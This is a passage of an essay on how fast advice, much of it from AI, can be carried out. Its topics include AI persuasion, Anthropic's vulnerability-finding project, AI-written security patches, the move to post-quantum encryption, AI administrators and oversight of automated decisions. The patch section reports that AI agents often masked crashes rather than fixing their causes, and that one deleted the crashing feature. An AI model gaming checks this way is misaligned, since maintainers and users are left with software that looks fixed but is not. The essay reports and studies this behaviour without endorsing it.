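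Open argument can be made fairer and still persuade people. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Honest persuaders lose little from such a rule. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, found that the AI did about as well when it provided facts without being told to persuade. A government could also make its chatbot write at human speed. The chatbot would then be about as persuasive as a well-trained debater, and people would have time to think.

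Evidence is mixed on whether admitting an AI's persuasive purpose makes it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, though the experiment could have missed a loss of up to about six points out of 11. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that disclosure did reduce persuasion. Its chatbot spoke for a campaign promoting a policy, and people may reasonably be warier of a campaigner than of someone correcting a factual mistake. A ministry promoting its own plan is more like the campaigner, so it should expect to lose some support by disclosing its purpose. It should disclose it anyway, because citizens who discover the purpose later may not believe the ministry's next warning.

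Better plans avoid most of this difficulty by giving people a good reason to cooperate. Smallpox teams won over families by letting patients stay at home, and a city can win over shopkeepers by digging at night and paying for lost trade. AI could help find such measures by asking thousands of residents what would make the work bearable. Some people will still refuse, and a government that respects their right to do so has to accept the delay.

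A government should also consider whether people want to hear from an AI. In a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, 46% of people said they were willing to trust AI systems, with 57% saying so in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. In an experiment in the United States and Britain, people judged political outreach more harshly when it tried to persuade them, and also when it came from an AI (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*). An organisation that uses AI to persuade people can therefore lose some of the trust it will need later, even if it succeeds in persuading them.

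People who do not trust an AI may still trust their nurse, and the AI can encourage them to ask. In the Chinese trial, almost half of the parents in the chatbot group went on to ask a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. If a national chatbot had the same effect, clinics would need enough nurses to answer parents' questions.

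## Two cases from 2026: software flaws and weakened encryption

Correct advice should take effect faster in software than almost anywhere else. A programmer can fix a flaw without a new law or a new factory, and copying the fix to a million computers costs almost nothing. In 2026 AI models found thousands of software flaws, as well as weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Hardly anyone disputes that people should fix the serious flaws and replace the weak encryption, so the two cases show how long it takes to carry out advice that most people agree with.

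### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many maintainers, the people who look after such projects, are volunteers.

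A flaw in an open-source program normally goes through six steps:

1. The model finds a possible flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. The firm or Anthropic reports it privately to the maintainers.
4. The maintainers write and test a patch, which is a correction to the code.
5. They release a new version of the program.
6. Everyone who uses the program installs the new version.

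The table shows how far the flaws had got, according to a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers fixed it | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Unknown |

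The reports include 3,225 that went straight to maintainers without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

The security company VulnCheck was more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted the same 37,966 findings, but wrote that Anthropic had made only 7,349 of them public and marked just 217 as fixed. Most of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger contain little more than dates, a status and a code that outsiders can use to verify the details later. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the entries into 4,866 flaws that maintainers know about but have not fixed, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

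In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) objects that VulnCheck counted the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger and ignored the 629 on the dashboard. The ledger also leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners fixed in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than VulnCheck's total for the whole project. But outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, and the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. All three sides have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, Cornelißen runs a small service that finds them, and Anthropic sells the model.

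The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably closer to the truth, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers. The share was 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. Even so, the number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week over that period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. Some of the flaws are too minor to be worth fixing, so the real backlog is smaller.

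Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in early October the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had roughly 9,000 more possible flaws but had reviewed only a few hundred more. Faster review, however, would mostly leave more flaws waiting for maintainers to fix. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Their time is the real bottleneck, so finding flaws even faster would barely speed up the fixes, as Amdahl's law implies.

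Companies that own their code can patch flaws much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster because they were fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a private reporting process.

### Forty-five reports in one email

The maintainers of curl, a program that phones, cars and servers use to transfer data, joined a free Anthropic service called OSS Scanner in late October. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that members get reports as soon as the model produces them, with no human review. On 5 November, the maintainers received one email reporting 45 security flaws.

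Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he spread the 45 reports over several days to spare his team. They agreed that five were security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

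Only 11% of the reports described real security flaws, far below the 94.2% that outside firms confirm. Much of the gap comes from how people define a flaw. Curl has recently become stricter about what it counts as a security problem, while the firms count a finding as valid even if the maintainers would never fix it. If ordinary bugs count too, 41 of curl's 45 reports (91%) were correct, so nearly all of the advice was right, though most of it wasn't important. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

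In late October, curl also began handling reports of minor flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. This lets attackers see these flaws earlier, but a few trusted people no longer have to do all the work.

### Patches written by AI

In 2026, researchers tested in several ways whether AI could also write the patches when maintainers are short of time. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws to fix, along with each program's code and an input that made the program crash. The best three agents stopped that crash more than 97% of the time. But when the researchers tried similar inputs and checked that the program still did its normal job, they found that those three had properly fixed only 57% to 59% of the flaws. The average across all 11 agents was 45%.

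Many of the failed patches blocked the crash where it appeared but didn't fix its cause. One agent stopped a crash by deleting the feature that crashed. Increasing the computing budget fivefold raised the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. However, Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, so agents should do better on typical flaws.

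The password-manager company 1Password got worse results. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (1Password, 2026) describes 6,080 attempts by two models to fix six flaws. Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that the team picked serious flaws less than two months old so that the models could not remember the official fix.

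| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

When the researchers gave the models only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, the share of clean fixes rose to just 31%. Even with an accurate diagnosis, the models usually failed to produce a clean fix. But all six flaws needed changes in several parts of a program, and the study did not include the strongest models then available, according to CyberScoop. Models have improved since, so the failure rates are probably lower now.

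Automatic tests miss some bad patches. *SoK* (2026), a review of a patching competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, looked at two coding agents' patches that had passed every automatic check. Experts read these patches and found that 38% of those from one agent and 46% of those from the other were wrong. So a maintainer has to read each patch before accepting it.

Whether an AI patch saves time depends on how long that reading takes. Suppose a maintainer needs *w* hours to write a patch and *c* hours to check one, and an AI patch is right with probability *p*. The maintainer checks the AI's patch first and writes a new one if it is wrong, which takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* hours on average. This beats writing the patch from scratch when

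*p* > *c*/*w*.

If writing a patch takes four hours and checking one takes an hour and a half, AI saves time only if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. At the 59% success rate of the best agent in *PatchBench*, the job takes about 3.1 hours, a saving of a fifth. At the 26% in the 1Password study, it takes about 4.5 hours, so the maintainer would do better without AI. Faster checking would help in both cases. In its comments on the 1Password study, Anthropic recommended testing patches by running them and having experts make the final decision.

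Funding helps only if it buys what maintainers need. SecurityWeek reports that in August 2026 Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Credits pay for more AI work, but maintainers mostly need more time to read it.

### Few flaws get exploited, but users install fixes slowly

VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with finding 442 publicly recorded flaws, and it found evidence of attackers using only two of them. This is reassuring, but the 442 exclude most of the unfixed flaws, whose details remain secret. Attackers may also have used some flaws without anyone noticing.

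If attackers only ever use one in 200 flaws, maintainers who knew which ones could ignore most reports. AI is not yet good at identifying those flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. An AI that ranked flaws accurately might help maintainers more than one that found twice as many.

A patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, a malicious program called WannaCry spread around the world through computers that still lacked the patch and disrupted at least a third of England's National Health Service trusts. The hospitals had correct advice, but they also had old machines, some of which ran medical equipment, and too few staff to update them all.

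This last step becomes more urgent as AI improves, because a public patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting a flaw. Security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before they publish details, to give users time to update. That may no longer be long enough once attackers have models that can work out the details from the patch.

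### Replacing encryption before someone breaks it

Encryption keeps data secret, and digital signatures prove who sent it. Both often rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time, but that a large enough quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that should be too hard for both kinds of computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began asking researchers for proposals in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024.

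Organisations can't safely wait until a working attack exists, because an enemy may already be storing encrypted messages to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality, which adds *S*, the time for which data must stay secret, to the lead time *L* for the switch. Data is safe only if the total is shorter than the warning time *W* before someone can break the old encryption:

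*L* + *S* < *W*.

If a foreign ministry needs four years to replace its encryption and its messages must stay secret for ten, the old encryption must remain unbroken for 14 years. Switching faster protects future messages but not those an enemy has already copied.

The switch has four main parts, which match the actions in recent official guidance:

1. The organisation makes an inventory of every place where it uses the old methods.
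2. It sets up new certificates, the digital documents that prove the identity of a website or device.
3. It gets updated products from its suppliers and installs them.
4. It replaces equipment that can't take an update.

AI can help a lot with the inventory, since it can search millions of lines of code for old encryption. It can't read the code inside a supplier's sealed device, so someone has to ask the supplier. New certificates are useful only once the computers at the other end accept them, so organisations have to keep the old ones running until then. The new signatures are much larger, which makes them hard for some small devices to handle. The smallest version of the main new standard takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Suppliers to the US government also need an approved laboratory to validate their encryption, which has often taken more than a year.

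Replacing equipment is probably the slowest part. Factory controllers, electricity meters and satellites can stay in service for decades, and some cannot be updated to use new encryption. If an agency's equipment lasts ten years and the agency replaces a tenth of it each year, it will replace 90% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2035. If it has to finish by the end of 2030, it will have replaced only 40%, and must replace the rest early or protect it another way.

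US agencies now face roughly that change. In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target for removing most of the risk from quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order brought the deadline forward to 2030, although some accounts give 2031. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. That estimate assumed the old timetable, and the earlier deadline will probably raise the cost because agencies will scrap more equipment before it wears out.

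Earlier replacements of encryption methods took longer than the government is now allowing. In 2001, NIST published a modern replacement for an old method called Triple DES, but it let agencies keep encrypting with Triple DES until the end of 2023. In 2005, researchers showed that SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, was weaker than its designers intended. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting certificates that used SHA-1 in January 2017, 12 years after that warning and about a month before researchers publicly demonstrated a practical break. NIST has given agencies until the end of 2030 to remove SHA-1 altogether.

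Some changes can be much quicker. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the traffic it handled from human users. Most users did not have to do anything, because a few companies control the main browsers and many of the servers, and browsers update themselves. This part of the switch keeps traffic secret. Switching the certificates that prove a website's identity is taking longer.

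### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations that run national security systems to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant methods. According to Otto, the advisory came 30 days before the start of an existing rule that requires new equipment for those systems to use such methods. The NSA and two other US government bodies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged companies to upgrade quickly. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported them in a *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but did not commit to a common deadline.

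Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had told the government first, and they are keeping their methods and the dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how much time passed between the discoveries and the warning.

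In terms of Mosca's inequality, AI has probably reduced *W* for some data without doing much yet to reduce *L*. People already had the right remedy, because NIST had published its standards more than two years earlier, but they now needed to finish adopting it sooner.

| Organisation | Date for completing the switch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems |
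| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030 (2031 in some accounts) |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish the switch several years from now. They can bring the date forward so far partly because they are young companies with modern software and plenty of programmers. A county hospital or a water company has older equipment and may have nobody who understands its encryption. Hurrying is also risky for them, since a badly planned update can shut down a working system. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most users to improve their general security and take a measured approach to the switch.

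### Making encryption easy to change

A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a separate finding, about the new encryption. NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about mathematical structures called lattices being hard to solve, and Anthropic's research weakened the case that these problems are as hard as experts had thought. The company said its method does not break either standard in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses in the older encryption are unrelated to this research.

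The two findings mean that organisations need to leave the old encryption quickly, but may one day have to leave the new encryption as well. That is a good reason to build systems that let people change the encryption method without rebuilding everything else, a property known as crypto-agility. NIST has already chosen alternatives that don't depend on lattices, including a signature method it standardised in 2024 and HQC, which it picked in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM.

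The extra work saves time on average if a second change is likely enough. Suppose an organisation needs five years to build the new method permanently into its products, and would need another five to switch again. Building an agile system takes six years, but a later switch takes only six months. If the chance of a second switch is *p*, the permanent design takes 5 + 5*p* years on average, and the agile one takes 6 + 0.5*p*. The agile design is quicker when *p* is above about 22%. These averages understate the agile design's value, because a second warning might leave much less than five years to respond.

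However, the agile design in this example leaves the old encryption in place for an extra year, which is a real risk now that the old encryption looks weaker. An organisation can reduce that risk by switching its most sensitive connections first, wherever a software update is enough, and by requiring agility in any new equipment it buys. Someone also has to turn off outdated methods in agile systems, because attackers may be able to exploit any that a system still accepts.

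Many browsers already combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both to read the data. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which older methods they weakened, so most organisations can't tell how much protection the older one still provides.

AI can also find weaknesses in a cryptographic method before anyone depends on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July the company's researchers significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a future standard. No product in use relied on HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argued that AI could not have become good at this work at a better time, because the world is now choosing new methods. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard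 problems encryption relies on.

Green's argument works best for methods like HAWK that are still candidates. But browsers and servers already use ML-KEM, and suppliers are building it into equipment that may last ten years or more. A ministry that buys such equipment in January 2027 should ask whether an update could replace ML-KEM. Otherwise, it may have to choose in a few years between scrapping the equipment and trusting encryption that experts doubt.

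## Could AI do the carrying out as well as the advising?

If a ministry needs new encryption, AI agents could recommend it and then write to every supplier, compare the replies, draft the contracts and install updates overnight. Lead times might shrink a great deal if AI did this kind of work in every public programme. The cause of each delay determines how much it would shrink and whether it should.

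### Processing, physical and consent delays

Processing delays are the time people spend reading, drafting, calculating and checking. Physical delays come from work on objects and bodies, such as digging a trench or waiting for a vaccine to take effect. Consent delays come from hearings, votes, appeals and bargaining, where people exercise their right to a say.

The hypothetical ten-year programme to replace a city's water network has all three. The table shows how long the programme would take if AI did all the paperwork instantly, and how long it would take if robots also dug ten times faster.

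| Kind of delay | Steps | Years now | With instant paperwork | With fast robots too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Design, drafting and contracts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical | Digging | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Consent | Council approval of the plan and tariff | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 2.4 |

Consent takes up a fifth of the time in the original programme but five-sixths of the time in the fastest version. With two years' warning of a threat, even the fastest version would finish about five months late.

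AI should usually shorten processing delays, because nobody benefits when paperwork waits. It should also shorten most physical delays, except those that protect people, such as the two months the FDA waited for signs of side effects. Consent delays are different, because they give people a chance to refuse.

AI could shorten many delays but not remove them. A 60-day notice period gives residents time to hear about a plan, read hundreds of pages and get advice. If AI explained the plan to every resident on the first day, a council could perhaps cut the period to 30 days and leave them just as well prepared. It could not cut the period to an hour, because residents also need to talk to their neighbours, and some will be ill, away or unwilling to use AI.

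### The case for AI administrators

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI could take over much of a bureaucracy's work. Henry Farrell and colleagues (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarise the argument before disputing it. Officials can attend to only a few things at once, so files pile up waiting for a decision. An AI as good as people at every kind of decision could work on all the files at the same time and treat similar cases alike. Bullock and colleagues accept that such a state might be harder to understand and leave its citizens less free.

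AI could also reduce how much of an instruction is lost on its way down an organisation. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and now works at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a chief executive's command loses something each time a manager passes it on. If each of five layers passes on 90% of what a minister intended, 59% reaches front-line staff. Thousands of AI agents could instead all read the minister's own words.

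In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Hall (2026) wants citizens to have AI working for them too. Hall imagines AI delegates that watch council meetings, file comments on proposed rules and apply for benefits that people never got round to claiming. Some might help make policy alongside human supervisors. Benefit claims seem the most promising use, since millions of eligible Americans may have missed their Covid payments.

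Delegates could also speed up bargaining without taking away anyone's say. An official who spends two hours with each of 400 shopkeepers needs 20 weeks. If every shopkeeper had a delegate, the city's AI could negotiate with all of them in an afternoon, and each shopkeeper could then accept or refuse. But a deal can leave everyone better off only if the total gains exceed the total costs. If a new pipe is worth €50 million to residents and costs shopkeepers and water sellers €10 million, residents can compensate them and still gain. If the costs are €60 million, full compensation would leave residents worse off.

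All this assumes that AI carries out a plan somebody has already chosen. It might save more time by choosing a different plan.

### Choosing a plan that people can carry out

An adviser that considers only benefits may recommend an excellent water network that the city will never build. A better adviser also considers how long each plan would take and how likely people are to block it. Suppose a new network is worth 100 points if the city finishes it in time, but has a 10% chance of that. A simpler remedy is worth 40 points and has a 90% chance. The expected benefits are 10 points for the network and 36 for the simpler remedy.

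Fukuyama's city may have a simpler remedy of this kind. In a trial in Dhaka, Bangladesh, published in 2019, Amy Pickering and colleagues fitted automatic chlorine dispensers to shared water taps. About 7.5% of young children using these taps had diarrhoea, compared with 10% of those using taps without chlorine. The devices needed no trenches and threatened few jobs. A city might still want new pipes to bring water into homes, but the dispensers could protect many children while the council argued about the pipes.

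Amodei makes a similar point about disease in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it, so a vaccine given only once would make the logistics much simpler. Releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, an inherited change that spreads through a wild population and can wipe it out, would be simpler still. He points out that this needs one or a few central actions rather than a campaign to treat millions of people.

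A plan that needs fewer participants can still need just as much consent. People can't opt out of a gene drive the way they can refuse a vaccine, and mosquitoes cross borders. A single government can also stop a plan that depends on one central step. In August 2025 researchers in Burkina Faso released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, as an early step towards using one. Less than two weeks later, the government ordered the project to stop.

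An adviser that tries to avoid refusals could also direct harm towards people who are less able to object. Wealthy neighbourhoods have lawyers and responsive councillors, so the plan for a new sewage works or motorway that draws the fewest objections often puts it near poorer people's homes. The adviser would have to give harm to people who cannot block a plan the same weight as harm to people who can. It is fair to choose a plan because it affects fewer people, but not because the people it affects are less able to object.

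The adviser also needs facts that people have reason to hide. A union that would accept €5 million has an incentive to demand €20 million. AI can make good guesses from past deals, but some costs of carrying out a plan become clear only once people start.

Even so, I think the best argument for giving AI a larger role is that workable plans can shorten all three kinds of delay while leaving the final decision with people.

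### Interests, trade-offs and rights

Fukuyama's objection, that interest groups and armed gangs keep cities from building good water systems, is mainly about delays in getting consent. An adviser can plan around shopkeepers and a union, or help the city compensate them. The water mafia is harder to deal with, because paying off an armed gang encourages others to arm themselves. The city probably needs police who will protect the crews laying the pipes. If the police are afraid of the gang or in its pay, a mayor might one day replace them with armed robots, which would get the pipes laid but also give the mayor a private army.

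Farrell and colleagues focus their criticism on processing delays, the delays that look easiest for AI to remove. They argue that administrators constantly choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. In the 1930s, for example, officials running America's public works programme had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Officials at every level make such choices and adjust to one another, so an AI that efficiently carried out orders from the top would leave out much of what they do.

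This is right about the choices. Intelligence alone can't settle how many weeks of lost trade are worth accepting to get clean water a month sooner, because the answer depends on what people value. But an AI can work out the options and ask the council to choose. Some of what looked like paperwork will therefore still involve consent delay, though a council that settles the principle once need not vote on every street.

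Their other criticism is that statistical models do well on common cases by doing worse on rare ones. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observed that an official can use an odd case to rethink what a policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned. Farrell and colleagues expect any AI descended from today's to share this weakness. Their criticism is less convincing than it was in 2019, because in 2026 AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, which are not common cases. But mathematicians can check a proof, and nobody has an equally clear test for whether a widow with an unusual pension deserves an exception.

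AI agents can also create consent delays. When Hall gave a group of agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they did almost nothing of substance. Hall considers this a solvable design problem, and one experiment can't show otherwise. But the result suggests that some delay comes from disagreement, which faster thinking does not remove.

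Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, so it would not bypass consent or start physical work without a required permit. He also says that governments should not hand their economic policy to an AI even if it could plan an economy, and he does not think it is ethical to coerce people who reject AI's benefits. Alignment therefore preserves people's right to refuse, but they may have less time to use it than they do now. For example, an aligned AI has to respect a 60-day notice period, but it can also help a council draft a law that shortens the period.

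### Objectors and applicants have AI too

These estimates assume that governments get faster while everyone else sends them the same amount of work. But the workload can also grow, as it has at arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

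On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. People may have only three active submissions at a time, and rejected papers count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026). The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by taking turns. A cap also can't do much if most of the growth in submissions comes from many people each submitting slightly more.

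Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. That is fair, but removing the cap would not give moderators more time. Better AI screening might, if authors trusted it to reject their papers.

Public bodies face the same pressure. In November 2025 The Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that charged £45 to search a planning application for grounds to object and write the letter. It also wrote speeches for residents to give to the planning committee. The couple who founded it had spent hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home, and wanted to help people who could not afford a specialist lawyer. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing cases that did not exist. These individual reports don't show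 how much time councils spend on such letters.

The extra work depends on what the letters contain. Planning officers can deal with a thousand copies of one letter quickly, but they have to consider each new relevant point. Suppose AI makes 80% of this work ten times faster, while officers do the other 20% at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, they can handle the same material about 3.6 times as fast. If residents send five times as much material, each application takes 1.4 times as long as it did before anyone had AI. Even if AI did its share instantly, each application would still take as long as it did before.

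Some of the extra load is valuable. A resident who finds a real danger in a plan has helped the council, and a family that claims a benefit it is entitled to has helped the programme reach its goal. Hall's delegates would add to the load deliberately. A council also can't follow arXiv's example and make a resident who has already objected twice wait until next month. It could charge a fee, but that would mostly deter people with little money.

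AI can group similar objections so that officers read each point once. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and colleagues quote, warned in 2024 that this works well for broad patterns and badly for new, specific information. If one resident in 5,000 mentions an old well under the street, that comment may matter more than all the others. Officers can look for comments like this by reading a random sample from the large groups, but a small sample will probably miss a single one.

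### What people lose when AI decides

Officials could save the most time by letting AI act without asking them. Spinellis points out in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that managers remain accountable for work they delegate. They need to define the outcome, set limits, check progress and say who to turn to if something goes wrong. Similarly, if an AI cuts off a resident's water by mistake, the resident needs an official who can restore it and has to answer for the error.

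A person can approve an AI's decisions without being in control of them. GARP, an association of risk managers, warns that supervisors may get more requests than they can examine, or be unable to intervene at a machine's speed, until "approval becomes a click". An official who must approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Hall argues that requiring a signature on every decision would lose the speed that makes AI useful, so governments should work out where human oversight is essential.

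Alternatively, the official could examine 20 random decisions a day properly, at 24 minutes each. If the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong, the official has a 64% chance of seeing an error on the first day and a 99% chance within a five-day week. But if it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the official has only about a 10% chance of seeing an error in a week, and about ten people receive wrong decisions in that time. Sampling catches common faults but can miss rare ones, so people with unusual cases still need a quick way to appeal to a person.

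Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly automation can go wrong. From 2015 the government used a computer program to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The program often spread a person's income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and been unemployed for six could appear to have cheated. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system reached about 20,000 a week. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

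Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a good AI would probably have noticed the flaw. But government lawyers advised in 2014 that this use of averages did not fit the law, and officials went ahead without changing it. Taking time to get consent can sometimes catch errors as well as protect rights. A debate in parliament might have delayed the scheme by a year and spared hundreds of thousands of people a false debt.

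Replacing officials with AI also concentrates power. Ball predicted in 2025 that leaders would have millions of AI agents that obey without question, and noted that this could give an American president far more control over the government. Today, a president who wants to do something illegal needs thousands of people to help, and some will refuse or tell a journalist. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more generally that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken the controls people have over the state and the economy, including voting.

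An aligned AI might also refuse illegal orders, and more reliably than a frightened official. But much depends on who trains it. Hall notes that AI companies own the agents people use and can change them at any time, and asks what would happen if a citizen told an agent to file a complaint against the company that made it. A government that ran its offices on one company's model would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

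### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited a February interview in which Amodei said people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

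Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry largely expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people in the industry share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting an AI developer who held this view.

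Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes AI governing society, but he distinguished that from AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating more such tasks could save lives, though he would slow or stop automation in some cases, including when AI builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision. On government, he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

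The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and that Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. Amodei also accused rival executives of using slogans about human control without changing what their companies build. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. All these companies sell products that automate more and more work, so their leaders may disagree less in practice than their public statements suggest.

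Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing roughly matches the kinds of delay. Most processing and physical work consists of tasks, while votes and appeals are part of governing. In the water programme, AI could design the network, write the contracts and schedule the crews, but the council would set the tariff.

However, some tasks also involve governing. An AI that schedules the crews also decides which district gets clean water first and which waits four years. Cutting off a household that hasn't paid is a routine billing task unless the household includes a newborn baby. The council can deal with much of this by setting the principles itself, such as that districts with the most illness come first and that nobody loses water without a chance to appeal to a person. AI can then apply those rules to thousands of streets and bills without waiting for another vote.

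Councils will find this harder when they are short of time. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects urgent problems caused by AI to overlap, so that governments make much of their AI policy while dealing with several at once. A mayor facing three emergencies in a week may let AI choose which district gets water first because nobody has had time to write a rule.

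## What to put in place before the advice arrives

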